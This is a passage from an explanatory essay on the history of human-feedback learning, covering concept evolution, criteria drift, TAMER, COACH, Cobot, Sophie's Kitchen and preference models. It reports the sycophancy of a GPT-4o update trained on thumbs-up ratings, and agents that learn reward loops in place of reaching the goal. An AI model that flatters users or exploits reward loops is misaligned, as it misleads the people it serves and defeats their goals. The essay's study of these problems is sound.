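Carelessness could explain some of those changes, but careless slips should go in both directions about equally often. If an expert changes 30 labels from yes to no and only seven from no to yes, the expert has probably become stricter. Six of the nine experts' changes showed a significant imbalance of this kind on a statistical test of symmetry. Nine people are too few to establish how common the problem is among labellers in general. Still, inexperience is not a good explanation, because these experts understood how training data affect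 a model.

A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose someone is labelling 40 web pages as travel or not travel. The first 20 include six restaurant pages, and the labeller marks all six as travel. Page 21 is for a pizzeria near the labeller's home. The labeller now decides that a travel page has to help somebody plan a trip, and rejects this page and the other five restaurant pages in the second half.

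The classifier receives 12 restaurant pages, six marked yes and six marked no. Unless it can tell them apart in some other way, it can do no better than give a new restaurant page a 50% chance of being about travel. By the labeller's final standard, six of the 40 labels are wrong, or 15%. Had six errors fallen at random among the 40 pages, only about two would have landed on restaurants, leaving ten rejections and two acceptances, and the classifier would probably have learned the right rule. The same number of errors does more damage when they all fall on the same kind of page.

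Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into named groups within the main categories. Amershi's slides give the example of labelling things "cat" or "not cat". Someone unsure about lions or cat posters can put each kind in its own group, then move, merge or split the groups as the definition becomes clearer. In the travel example, the labeller could have put the first six restaurant pages in one group and moved them all to "not travel" after seeing the pizzeria. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items.

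People who used structured labelling revised their decisions more often, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to ordinary labelling. Revising helps consistency because it lets a person bring early labels into line with a later standard. But a person can also apply a bad definition consistently, so consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate. There may also be no answer key to check them against, because the person labelling defines the category.

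### Criteria drift in language-model evaluation

In 2024 Shankar and colleagues described a similar change among people using EvalGen, a system for evaluating language model outputs. People revised their standards for good output while grading it, which the researchers called *criteria drift*.

Open-ended text gives people many reasons to revise their criteria. Someone who wants summaries of news articles may ask for accuracy and brevity, and only think to forbid invented quotations after reading a summary that contains one. A grading scheme fixed before they saw the model's output would miss that criterion.

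In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) designed a workflow in which the standards are expected to change. They first interviewed five practitioners building applications such as banking chatbots and tools for summarising call-centre conversations. The practitioners described repeatedly finding new failures and rewriting their prompts, the natural-language instructions given to a model. One had spent two months solely adjusting prompts and eventually had to settle for the accuracy they had reached.

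In Lee and Kahng's system, a user starts with a policy and a prompt. The community in their example wants to allow playful banter with slang that a general-purpose moderation filter would block. The system proposes messages that the current instructions may not clearly cover and shows how the model handles them. When the model gets one wrong, the user marks it and writes a short reason. The system then generates similar messages for the user to label, to help find where the boundary lies. All these labels go into a growing test set. The user revises the prompt and compares the model's responses before and after. Another language model helps by judging the responses using the user's labels.

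In a controlled study with 16 participants, people using this system wrote more detailed instructions, with explicit boundaries and examples, than people using a baseline. They also built larger test sets, produced more consistent changes in the model's behaviour and were more satisfied. Some of this is to be expected, since the tool prompts people for reasons and generates test cases for them. Users also have to put the boundary into words, which is more interesting for concept evolution because a reason such as "friendly insults are fine between regulars" can be applied to earlier cases, while a bare yes or no is hard to apply that way.

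A growing test set can also preserve old mistakes. If the user first permits a certain insult and later decides to ban it, the early label will count against a prompt that correctly follows the new policy. The user still needs to go back and change the early labels, and the groups in structured labelling would help with this.

Prompting also brings back the speed of Crayons, which training large models can't match. Lee and Kahng point out that developers can now revise a prompt in seconds. They can look at an error, change the instruction and look again.

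### A reward model with two standards in its data

A reward model fitted to a fixed batch of comparisons has no such loop. Suppose a labeller compares pairs of answers that differ only in length. In the first 600 comparisons, the labeller chooses the longer answer 80% of the time because it seems more thorough. After reading many padded answers, the labeller comes to value brevity and chooses the longer one in only 30% of the next 400 comparisons.

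The usual statistical model of paired choices says that

Pr(longer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_long − *r*_short)),

where *r* is the reward given to each answer. If the longer answer wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Comparisons | Longer answer chosen | Fitted advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 600 | 480 (80%) | +1.39 |
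| Next 400 | 120 (30%) | −0.85 |
| All 1,000 | 600 (60%) | +0.41 |

The labeller strongly preferred longer answers at first, but preferred shorter ones by the end. The reward model learns a mild preference for longer answers, which the labeller never held. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards longer answers because they earn slightly more reward. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model limits how far this goes, but the push is in the wrong direction by the labeller's current standard.

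Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the engineers more certain of the +0.41. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same batch would not expose the problem. The reward model would pick the longer answer and be right about 60% of the time, and the engineers could easily conclude that labellers are inconsistent about length. With dozens of labellers who change their minds at different times, the pattern would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

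Engineers could detect the change in this example from the dates on the comparisons, if the kinds of answers being compared had stayed the same. Otherwise, they could ask labellers to repeat some early comparisons, as the nine experts did with their 200 pages. If the standard has changed, the engineers could give more weight to recent comparisons or replace the old ones. Collecting new comparisons of an improved model's answers also helps, but if the engineers just add them to the old batch, the reward model will still average the two standards.

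### Learning or noise

Engineers would need some reason to think the later standard is better before discarding the old comparisons. Changes that go equally in both directions are probably noise, and averaging is a sensible way to deal with them. A change in one direction suggests that the standard has moved, but it may have moved for a bad reason. A tired labeller might start to favour short answers because they are quicker to read. Someone who has just graded 50 terrible answers might be too generous to a mediocre one. The Wekinator students adjusted their goals to the network's abilities, which shows that people's expectations can change to fit the system they are supposed to be teaching.

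A better test is to show people their earlier and later judgements of the same item and ask which they stand by. If they can explain the change and would apply it to similar items they labelled before, it is reasonable to treat the change as learning. The travel labeller could do this easily, since the pizzeria had exposed a gap in the original definition. A labeller who was just tired would have more trouble. People can invent explanations after the fact, so this test is not conclusive, but it gives information a reward model can't get from the choices alone.

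The error model that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 has no term for a person whose idea of a good answer changes, a problem that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick raised six years later. The two fields did have some contact. The CueFlik team presented *Designing for End-User Interactive Concept Learning in CueFlik* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) at a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But that was five years before the paper on concept evolution, and a workshop talk is weak evidence that RL researchers knew of the work.

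Preference-based alignment has *neglected* concept evolution. The finding is relevant to any reward model trained on judgements collected over weeks or months, but the basic RLHF procedure neither repeats labelling to detect a change nor lets labellers revise their earlier choices.

Criteria drift is much the same phenomenon as concept evolution, in a new setting. But EvalGen continues HCI's own study of how people judge and correct software, so it doesn't show alignment researchers taking up the idea. Even HCI researchers don't always connect the two concepts. In their review of earlier research, Lee and Kahng discuss Kulesza's work on explanations under the heading of interactive machine learning and criteria drift under the heading of alignment, but they don't mention concept evolution under either.

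## Teaching by reward and punishment: Sophie's Kitchen, TAMER and COACH

Users taught Crayons and CueFlik with labelled examples. Some RL researchers tried a more basic kind of teaching, in which a person watches an agent act and rewards or punishes it. A person can supply the numerical rewards that an RL agent normally gets from a formula, but people don't give rewards the way a formula does, and much of this research has been about working out what their rewards mean.

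### Cobot and its 254 trainers

One of the first agents of this kind, Cobot, joined the conversation in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in imaginary rooms and typed actions such as hugging each other. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how the agent learned from users' reactions. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, remarking on the mood of the room or staying silent. It could also start a "roll call", a local game in which somebody announced a complaint, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and others joined in. Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, and the program also counted hugs as weaker rewards and spanks as weaker punishments.

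From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. Most users (218) gave 20 or fewer, while one, User M, gave 594. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everybody. Cobot therefore learned a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. The policy for User M, who loved roll calls, chose them 99% of the time. Most users' policies chose almost at random, because those users had given too little feedback to reveal a preference.

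Cobot got worse by the standard measure in RL, average reward over time. This doesn't necessarily mean people disliked it. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes it as one of the objects people there interacted with most, though much of that was due to its other abilities, such as reporting statistics about who talked to whom. The earlier paper offers two explanations for the decline. Users valued novelty, so a joke they had once rewarded might irritate them months later. And once Cobot was behaving as someone wanted, that person saw no need to keep rewarding it. The second explanation is better supported, because User M and another devoted trainer gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their preferences. But they may also have grown bored with training. A lack of reward could mean that a user was satisfied, bored or absent, and the agent had no way to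 distinguish these cases.

### Rewarding an empty bowl

Cobot's users came and went as they pleased, which made their behaviour hard to study. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied human teachers in a laboratory instead. They built a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state.

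Participants sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one. The researchers told participants that they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Participants could also click on an object while dragging to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored the object, and the researchers had added the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

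Eighteen people played, and each earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one taught her the task. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so her improvement can't account for this. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it, but the study could not separate these explanations.

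Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. They must have been showing her what to pick up next, not praising something she had done, since leaving the bowl on the shelf is no part of baking a cake. The algorithm could not interpret this as guidance, so it credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. If she had turned towards the shelf, the reward made her more likely to turn that way again but taught her nothing about the bowl. Many participants noticed that object rewards "did not seem to be working" and stopped using them.

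Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's teachers gave more rewards as training went on. The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of the session, though Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. In interviews, people said they realised their feedback was helping, even though the improvement came in jumps. The two results are compatible, because Sophie's teachers had a single session, a clear task and money at stake, while Cobot's users had five months and no particular target. The amount of feedback probably depends on whether the teacher thinks there is still something worth teaching.

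About 200 people took part in later studies with modified versions of the game. In one version, a person could direct Sophie's attention to an object, and she would then try actions involving it. Amershi and colleagues report that this significantly improved her learning. Another lesson from the project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, is that an agent should show people what it is about to do, for instance by looking at an object before reaching for it. A teacher who can see that Sophie is about to put the eggs in the oven can intervene.

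Two other studies suggest that people prefer to do more than evaluate an agent's actions. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which users could teach missions to a simulated drone through demonstrations, examples of a concept or feedback. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally used it after the other methods. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used an agent driving an underpowered car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ten students judged the agent's actions and ten others suggested its next action. Students who suggested actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was more accurate.

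That comparison favoured suggestions, because the experimenters had explained the solution beforehand, and a person can only recommend an action if they know what to do. The students who gave suggestions also rated the agent as better at following their advice, but this result deserves little weight because the researchers set their threshold for significance at 0.1146, exactly the p-value they obtained.

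### TAMER: predicting the trainer

Sophie's algorithm treated a person's reward as if it came from the environment. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, thought this wasted much of what the person knew. In ordinary RL, an agent that loses a game has to work out which of its earlier moves caused the loss. But a trainer watching Tetris can see at once that a piece has landed badly, even if the harm will only come several pieces later. Because the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences, the agent only has to learn what the trainer approves of, without adding up future rewards.

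Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), does this with a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*), which predicts the reward the person would give for action *a* in situation *s*. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the trainer then presses the key for reward or punishment, TAMER subtracts its prediction from the actual signal *h* and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. For example, if it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and TAMER raises its prediction for that action and similar ones. If the trainer does nothing, TAMER leaves the predictions unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may not be looking. Silence therefore doesn't lower the predictions the way it lowered Cobot's average.

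TAMER also has to allow for human reaction times. In the task with the underpowered car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken further actions by the time a trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal was a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25%, and each of the two before that gets 37.5%.

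Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable method that learned without a person was clearing about five lines by then, and reached 50 only after 120 games. Other kinds of algorithm eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Human teaching gave the agents a quick start but did not make them good players in the long run. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In the car task, the four of 19 trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

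### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

TAMER ignores future rewards, whereas most RL agents weigh them with a discount factor, γ. A reward one step ahead counts for γ times its value, a reward two steps ahead for γ² times its value, and so on. Programmers who write a reward formula by hand rarely set γ below 0.9. When people give the rewards, an agent with γ that high can learn to avoid the goal its trainer wants it to reach.

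Suppose a trainer praises steps towards a goal and punishes steps away from it more mildly, so that an agent going back and forth earns about 0.25 a step. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which there is nothing more to collect. Going back and forth for ever is worth

0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.25γ² + … = 0.25 / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of stepping onto the goal | Better choice |
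|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TAMER) | 0.25 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 25 | 1 | Loop |

The two choices are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.75. Above that, the agent does best by never finishing, so an agent that behaves this way has learned correctly from its rewards. This happens because the trainer gives a net positive reward for going back and forth. If that reward were zero or slightly negative, reaching the goal would be better at every discount factor.

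Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They later reported, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), that 86.6% of trainers created such circuits while teaching a simulated robot to cross a small maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Agents that looked only a little way ahead did best, and performance collapsed as the discount factor approached 1. The far-sighted agents that did well had trainers who punished more.

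Earlier researchers had already chosen short-sighted agents, apparently without noticing the pattern. Cobot used a discount factor of 0.7 and Sophie used 0.75. A project on training a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but the arm's controller acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second (200 steps) away counted for only about 13% of its value.

Short-sightedness puts more work on the trainer, who has to approve or correct each step of the route instead of conveying the destination. An alternative is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it count the rewards it earns afterwards. Suppose the route takes four moves, worth 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent one step from the goal can now expect about 4.7 from repeating the route, compared with 2.5 from the loop. Knox and Stone (2013) presented this approach in *Learning Non-Myopically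 from Human-Generated Reward*, at an HCI conference on intelligent user interfaces. The 2014 article calls it the first success with far-sighted learning from human reward, and gives evidence that the agents coped better with changes to the maze.

The remedy worked in a maze of 30 squares, where the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. In larger tasks, an agent can usually update only the values of situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed a similar limit, positive bias caused trouble again, even in the version that never ended.

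### Feedback as a message

Most of Knox and Stone's trainers evidently didn't think of rewards as incentives, since they gave them in a way that let the learner collect them endlessly. In 2015 the psychologist Mark Ho and three colleagues compared two accounts of what people are doing when they reward a learner. In the first, the reward is an incentive, and the teacher expects the learner to collect as much of it as possible. In the second, it is a message, such as "that was right", and the teacher expects the learner to work out from it what to do.

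In a virtual animal-training task, people's feedback fitted the second account better. They also tended to create reward cycles that an agent maximising its total could exploit. Such cycles are a mistake if rewards are incentives, but they make sense if rewards are messages. Someone who says "good" each time a dog turns back towards home doesn't want it to wander off so that it can turn back again. The empty bowl in Sophie's Kitchen also fits this account, since a reward given before the action can only work as a message. People may still use rewards as incentives in some cases. Teachers have little reason to worry about a virtual dog's motivation in a short experiment, and some of Sophie's teachers did think that she needed encouragement.

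### COACH and the moving standard

If a reward is a message, its meaning may depend on what the learner usually does. A piano teacher might praise a beginner for playing a piece slowly without mistakes and criticise an advanced student for the same performance. In 2009 Knox and Stone guessed that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment to test it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

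Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. They were told in advance that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels running from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. For the first two rounds, each dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all three groups were judging the same behaviour.

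COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm in the same paper, assumes that feedback follows what RL researchers call the advantage of an action:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the long-term value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then behaving as usual. *V* is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the trainer values the path through the green squares at 0, the detour at 5 and the shortest route at 10. The detour's advantage is +5 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares, 0 for one that usually takes the detour, and −5 for one that usually takes the shortest route. The table compares these predictions with the average feedback for the first step of the third round.

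| Dog's earlier behaviour | Predicted feedback for the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | Positive | +9.8 |
| Detour | Zero | −18.3 |
| Shortest route | Negative | −10.8 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. An algorithm that assumes a fixed reward for each action, as TAMER does, can't represent this. But the results don't quite match the advantage function either. The advantage function predicts no feedback for the dog that repeated its usual detour, yet that dog received the harshest average score, though the difference from the third group was not statistically significant. Participants may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that people's standards change, but weaker evidence that they change as COACH assumes. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people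 took part.

COACH adjusts the agent's policy directly, without first building a model of the trainer's rewards. If π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine it, the update after feedback *f* is

Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*).

The gradient ∇π is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π compensates for the agent trying likely actions more often. Suppose a robot has two actions, with a separate preference score for each, and currently stays still 20% of the time. If the trainer gives +1 when it stays still and α is 0.1, the probability of staying still rises to about 23%. Feedback of −1 would lower it, and no feedback would leave it unchanged. If the trainer's feedback follows the advantage function, these updates lead to a policy that no small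 change would improve, though a very different one might still be better.

COACH differs from TAMER when a trainer starts giving fewer rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot trained with TAMER was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

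For example, suppose TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. The single reward was worth only 1, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying, perhaps to 2.6, which put it below the prediction for driving. The trainer had meant to encourage staying, but the reward made TAMER favor driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

COACH learned all five of the behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. For one of the two that TAMER failed to learn, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. He taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how the algorithm worked, so the study shows that COACH can learn from a skilled trainer, but not how well it would learn from an ordinary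 one.

### What deep RL kept

Later versions of TAMER and COACH used deep neural networks. Deep TAMER, which Stone helped to develop in 2017, learned to play the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen with about 15 minutes of human feedback. Deep COACH, which Bignold and colleagues mention as an extension of COACH, represented the agent's policy with a deep network. Both methods still required a person to watch the agent as it learned.

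In the 2017 work on human preferences, people instead compared recorded clips. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) group this work with Sophie's Kitchen, as systems in which people shape the reward function. However, Sophie's teachers chose when to offer criticism, while the people comparing clips answered queries. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote the survey for HCI researchers, who they note had not widely adopted interactive RL.

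Preference-based alignment inherited TAMER's central idea of learning a model that predicts human judgements and letting the agent act on the predictions. Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER as a method that also learned a reward function, in simpler settings. TAMER was only one of their sources, since they took their way of asking for feedback from preference-based RL. Their agents also added up predicted rewards over time, which TAMER avoided.

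Comparisons remove the most obvious effect of positive bias. A generous labeller might score two answers at 7 and 9, and a stern one might give them 2 and 4, but both prefer the second answer. The statistical model of paired choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change the predicted choice.

That creates a less obvious problem, because comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the general level of the reward. In the loop example, subtracting 0.5 from every reward wouldn't change any of these comparisons. But the agent would lose 0.25 on each step of the loop and earn 0.5 at the goal, so even a far-sighted agent would go straight to the goal. Two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well can produce opposite behaviour. An engineer training an agent that can choose when to finish has to set the level some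 other way.

The positive-circuits problem did not carry over to ordinary RLHF, where a chatbot is trained on single answers. Each answer receives one score and ends the episode, so the chatbot cannot loop to collect more reward. The problem could return for agents that collect a learned reward at every step of a long task.

The moving standard in the virtual-dog experiment also matters less when people compare actions. If feedback follows the advantage function, it subtracts the same *V* from the values of two actions in the same situation, so *V* cancels when a person compares them. COACH's finding therefore did not carry over to comparisons of answers to the same prompt, though people's idea of a good answer can still change for other reasons. In COACH, the person's feedback already included this subtraction. RL algorithms for language models commonly do a similar one themselves, by estimating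 the reward the model would usually earn and rewarding an answer for exceeding it.

People have less scope to communicate through reward in RLHF, because a teacher can only adapt a message to a learner they can observe. Participants in Sophie's Kitchen discovered in a single session that Sophie learned in jumps and that object rewards did nothing. A contractor who ranks four answers and never sees the effect on the model can't make such discoveries. Ho and colleagues' finding did not carry over to that kind of work, mainly because the procedure gave contractors no chance to teach. The finding would apply again if labellers could watch the model change.

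A labeller could give guidance, though, without watching the model learn, by saying what a better answer would contain. InstructGPT's contractors did write demonstrations in the first stage, much as the drone's teachers had begun with other methods before giving feedback. But when they ranked answers, a contractor who saw that all four had left out the same fact could only put them in order. The basic RLHF procedure therefore left out the kind of guidance that was the lesson of Sophie's Kitchen. This omission has a reasonable defence. Knox and Stone had argued for evaluative feedback partly because people can judge behaviour that they couldn't produce themselves, and a labeller who can't solve a problem may still recognise the better of two solutions. The defence is much weaker for everyday requests, where the labeller often knows exactly what is missing.

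Evaluative feedback returned on a large scale in 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal for an update to GPT-4o. It soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. A thumbs-up resembles a hug for Cobot because the user volunteers it, it concerns a single output, and most people don't bother. Cobot's lesson about silence therefore applies to these ratings, though not to the comparisons made by paid labellers, who have to answer every question. Suppose 1,000 people receive a good answer and 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 100 people receive a bad answer and 20% click thumbs-down. The developer sees 20 ratings of each kind, although ten out of eleven people got a good answer. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, which it could estimate by surveying a random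 sample of users, for instance.

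## Learning from comparisons: animation galleries and Atari games

A person who hugs Cobot or gives a chatbot a thumbs-up is judging one thing on its own. Other programs showed people several pictures or animations and used their choices to generate new ones. Artists had been using such programs for about thirty years when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between video clips to train agents to play Atari games.

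### Breeding pictures

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an early program of this kind for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew branching, insect-like figures from a few numbers, or genes, that set features like the number and angle of the branches. The user picked a figure, and the program drew mutated copies of it for the next choice. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims applied the same procedure to mathematical formulas that set the colour of every pixel in an image. *Breaking the Mould* (2020) credits Sims with founding evolutionary art and compares the user's role to that of an animal or plant breeder.

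The general method is interactive evolutionary computation. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate with a formula, breeds a new generation from the best ones and repeats. In the interactive version, a person does the scoring, which suits goals that nobody can put into a formula. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) reviewed about 250 papers on the method, covering uses from hearing aids to marketing data. In one project, three professional tasters guided a program that blended five kinds of coffee bean until they couldn't tell the result from a target coffee.

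Takagi considered fatigue the biggest remaining problem. People could usually manage no more than 10 or 20 generations, and each generation had to be small enough to fit on a screen or, for sounds, for the user to remember. Some remedies changed how people gave their judgments. Nobody can reliably tell a score of 62 from 63, so Takagi's group tried replacing a fine scale with five or seven levels. People found this significantly less tiring, and in simulations the lost precision did no real harm in the first 10 or 20 generations. Another group held knockout tournaments between pairs of animations. Finding the best of 16 takes only 15 comparisons, but the ranking below the winner is unreliable, because the second-best animation may lose to the winner in the first round.

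Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2008) presented a different remedy in *Picbreeder*, a paper at CHI, the main HCI conference. Users of their website could publish an image they had bred, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. In a longer article, also titled *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that a published image had gone through an average of 20 generations in its last user's session, and 151 including those of its ancestors. Only about 2% of the top-rated images had taken 20 generations or fewer.

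These figures show that people can search much further together than one tired person can alone, but not that the extra breeding produced better pictures. The top-rated images had taken an average of 154 generations, hardly more than the average for all published images, and the correlation between generations and ratings was only 0.088.

Picbreeder also did not have to reconcile its users' tastes, because each user took a branch in their own direction. Earlier group systems had merged everyone's votes, which Secretan and colleagues thought led to mediocre results when people disagreed. Cobot addressed the same problem with a separate policy for each user.

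### A model in place of the person

Some researchers tried to reduce fatigue by predicting what the user would choose. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks on a user's preferences so that the networks could continue evolving similar images without the user. Takagi describes another system that predicted scores for 200 candidates and showed the user only the best ten.

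A robot project from 2001 was even closer to RLHF. While a small robot was learning to avoid obstacles, a person shone a light on its sensors whenever it did something undesirable. The program used these signals to build a model of the person's preferences, and training then continued with the model in place of the person.

In *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005) used a user's judgements of which solutions were better. According to the University of Illinois, their method combines these judgements into an overall order, fits a "synthetic fitness" to that order, and searches for solutions that score well on it. The synthetic fitness serves much the same purpose as a reward model.

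These predictors often had trouble with the scores people gave them. Takagi pointed out that users judge each image against the others in its generation, so the same image might earn a 4 early on and a 2 later, when the other images are better, which turns the old scores into noise. Differences between users also caused trouble. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, an undated study of designing a tiny vibrating component, four simple rules predicted the user's score 77% of the time and halved the human effort. Four machine learning methods did well in validation but could not match this on the user test data, because users scored so differently. A comparison avoids part of the problem, because the person judges both items at the same time and needs no scale.

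### From choices to numbers

An algorithm that searches for good items still needs numbers, and statistical models of choice provide them. In 1927 Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item is its underlying value plus a random error, and that the person chooses whichever item makes the better impression. If the errors follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing A over B is

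Pr(A chosen) = Φ((*f*_A − *f*_B) / (√2 σ)),

where *f* is an item's underlying value and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The √2 appears because the difference between two impressions contains two errors. If the values are 2 and 1 and σ is 1, the person chooses the first item about 76% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is the one already applied to the labeller who came to prefer shorter answers. Its curve is slightly different from Thurstone's and easier to calculate:

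Pr(A chosen) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)).

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied this formula to pairs of video clips, with *r* as the predicted reward summed over every step of a clip. They compared it to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model predicts total rewards of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Since e² is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, the chance that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training minimizes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they pick the second, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.

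Training then adjusts the predictions in proportion to how surprising the answer was. An answer favouring the first clip widens the gap between the two rewards with a weight of 0.27, and one favouring the second narrows it with a weight of 0.73. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, so it also narrows the gap.

Allowing for one random answer in ten makes the predicted probability 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability, plus 0.05. This changes the prediction most when the Bradley–Terry probability is close to 0 or 1.

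| Predicted rewards | Person's choice | Loss without the allowance | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | First clip | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 1 | Second clip | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 and 0 | Second clip | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Without the allowance, one wrong arrow-key press on an obvious pair could influence the reward model more than many careful answers on difficult pairs.

### How a gallery chooses its next question

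*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) used Thurstone's model to help artists design the surfaces of objects in computer graphics. The typical artist it describes knows how a metal surface should look but not what the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient" does, so they move one slider after another and wait for each new picture. In the paper's preference gallery, the artist instead saw two rendered spheres and picked the one they preferred.

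The gallery used a Gaussian process to learn from these answers. This statistical method assumes that similar settings have similar values, and it predicts a value μ for every possible setting, with an uncertainty *s*. Such models are still in use. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents five for preferences between objects, and the models it covers can allow for people who can't perceive small differences.

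Brochu and colleagues realised that the gallery didn't have to learn the artist's opinion of every surface. It only had to be accurate near the best one. They therefore chose the next image by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it might beat the best image so far:

EI = (μ − μ⁺) Φ(*d*) + *s* φ(*d*), with *d* = (μ − μ⁺) / *s*.

Here μ⁺ is the predicted value of the best image so far, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The first term favors images with high predicted values, and the second favors images whose values are uncertain. The made-up figures below use μ⁺ = 1.

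| Candidate image | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small variation on the best | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Rather different surface | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Unexplored extreme | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

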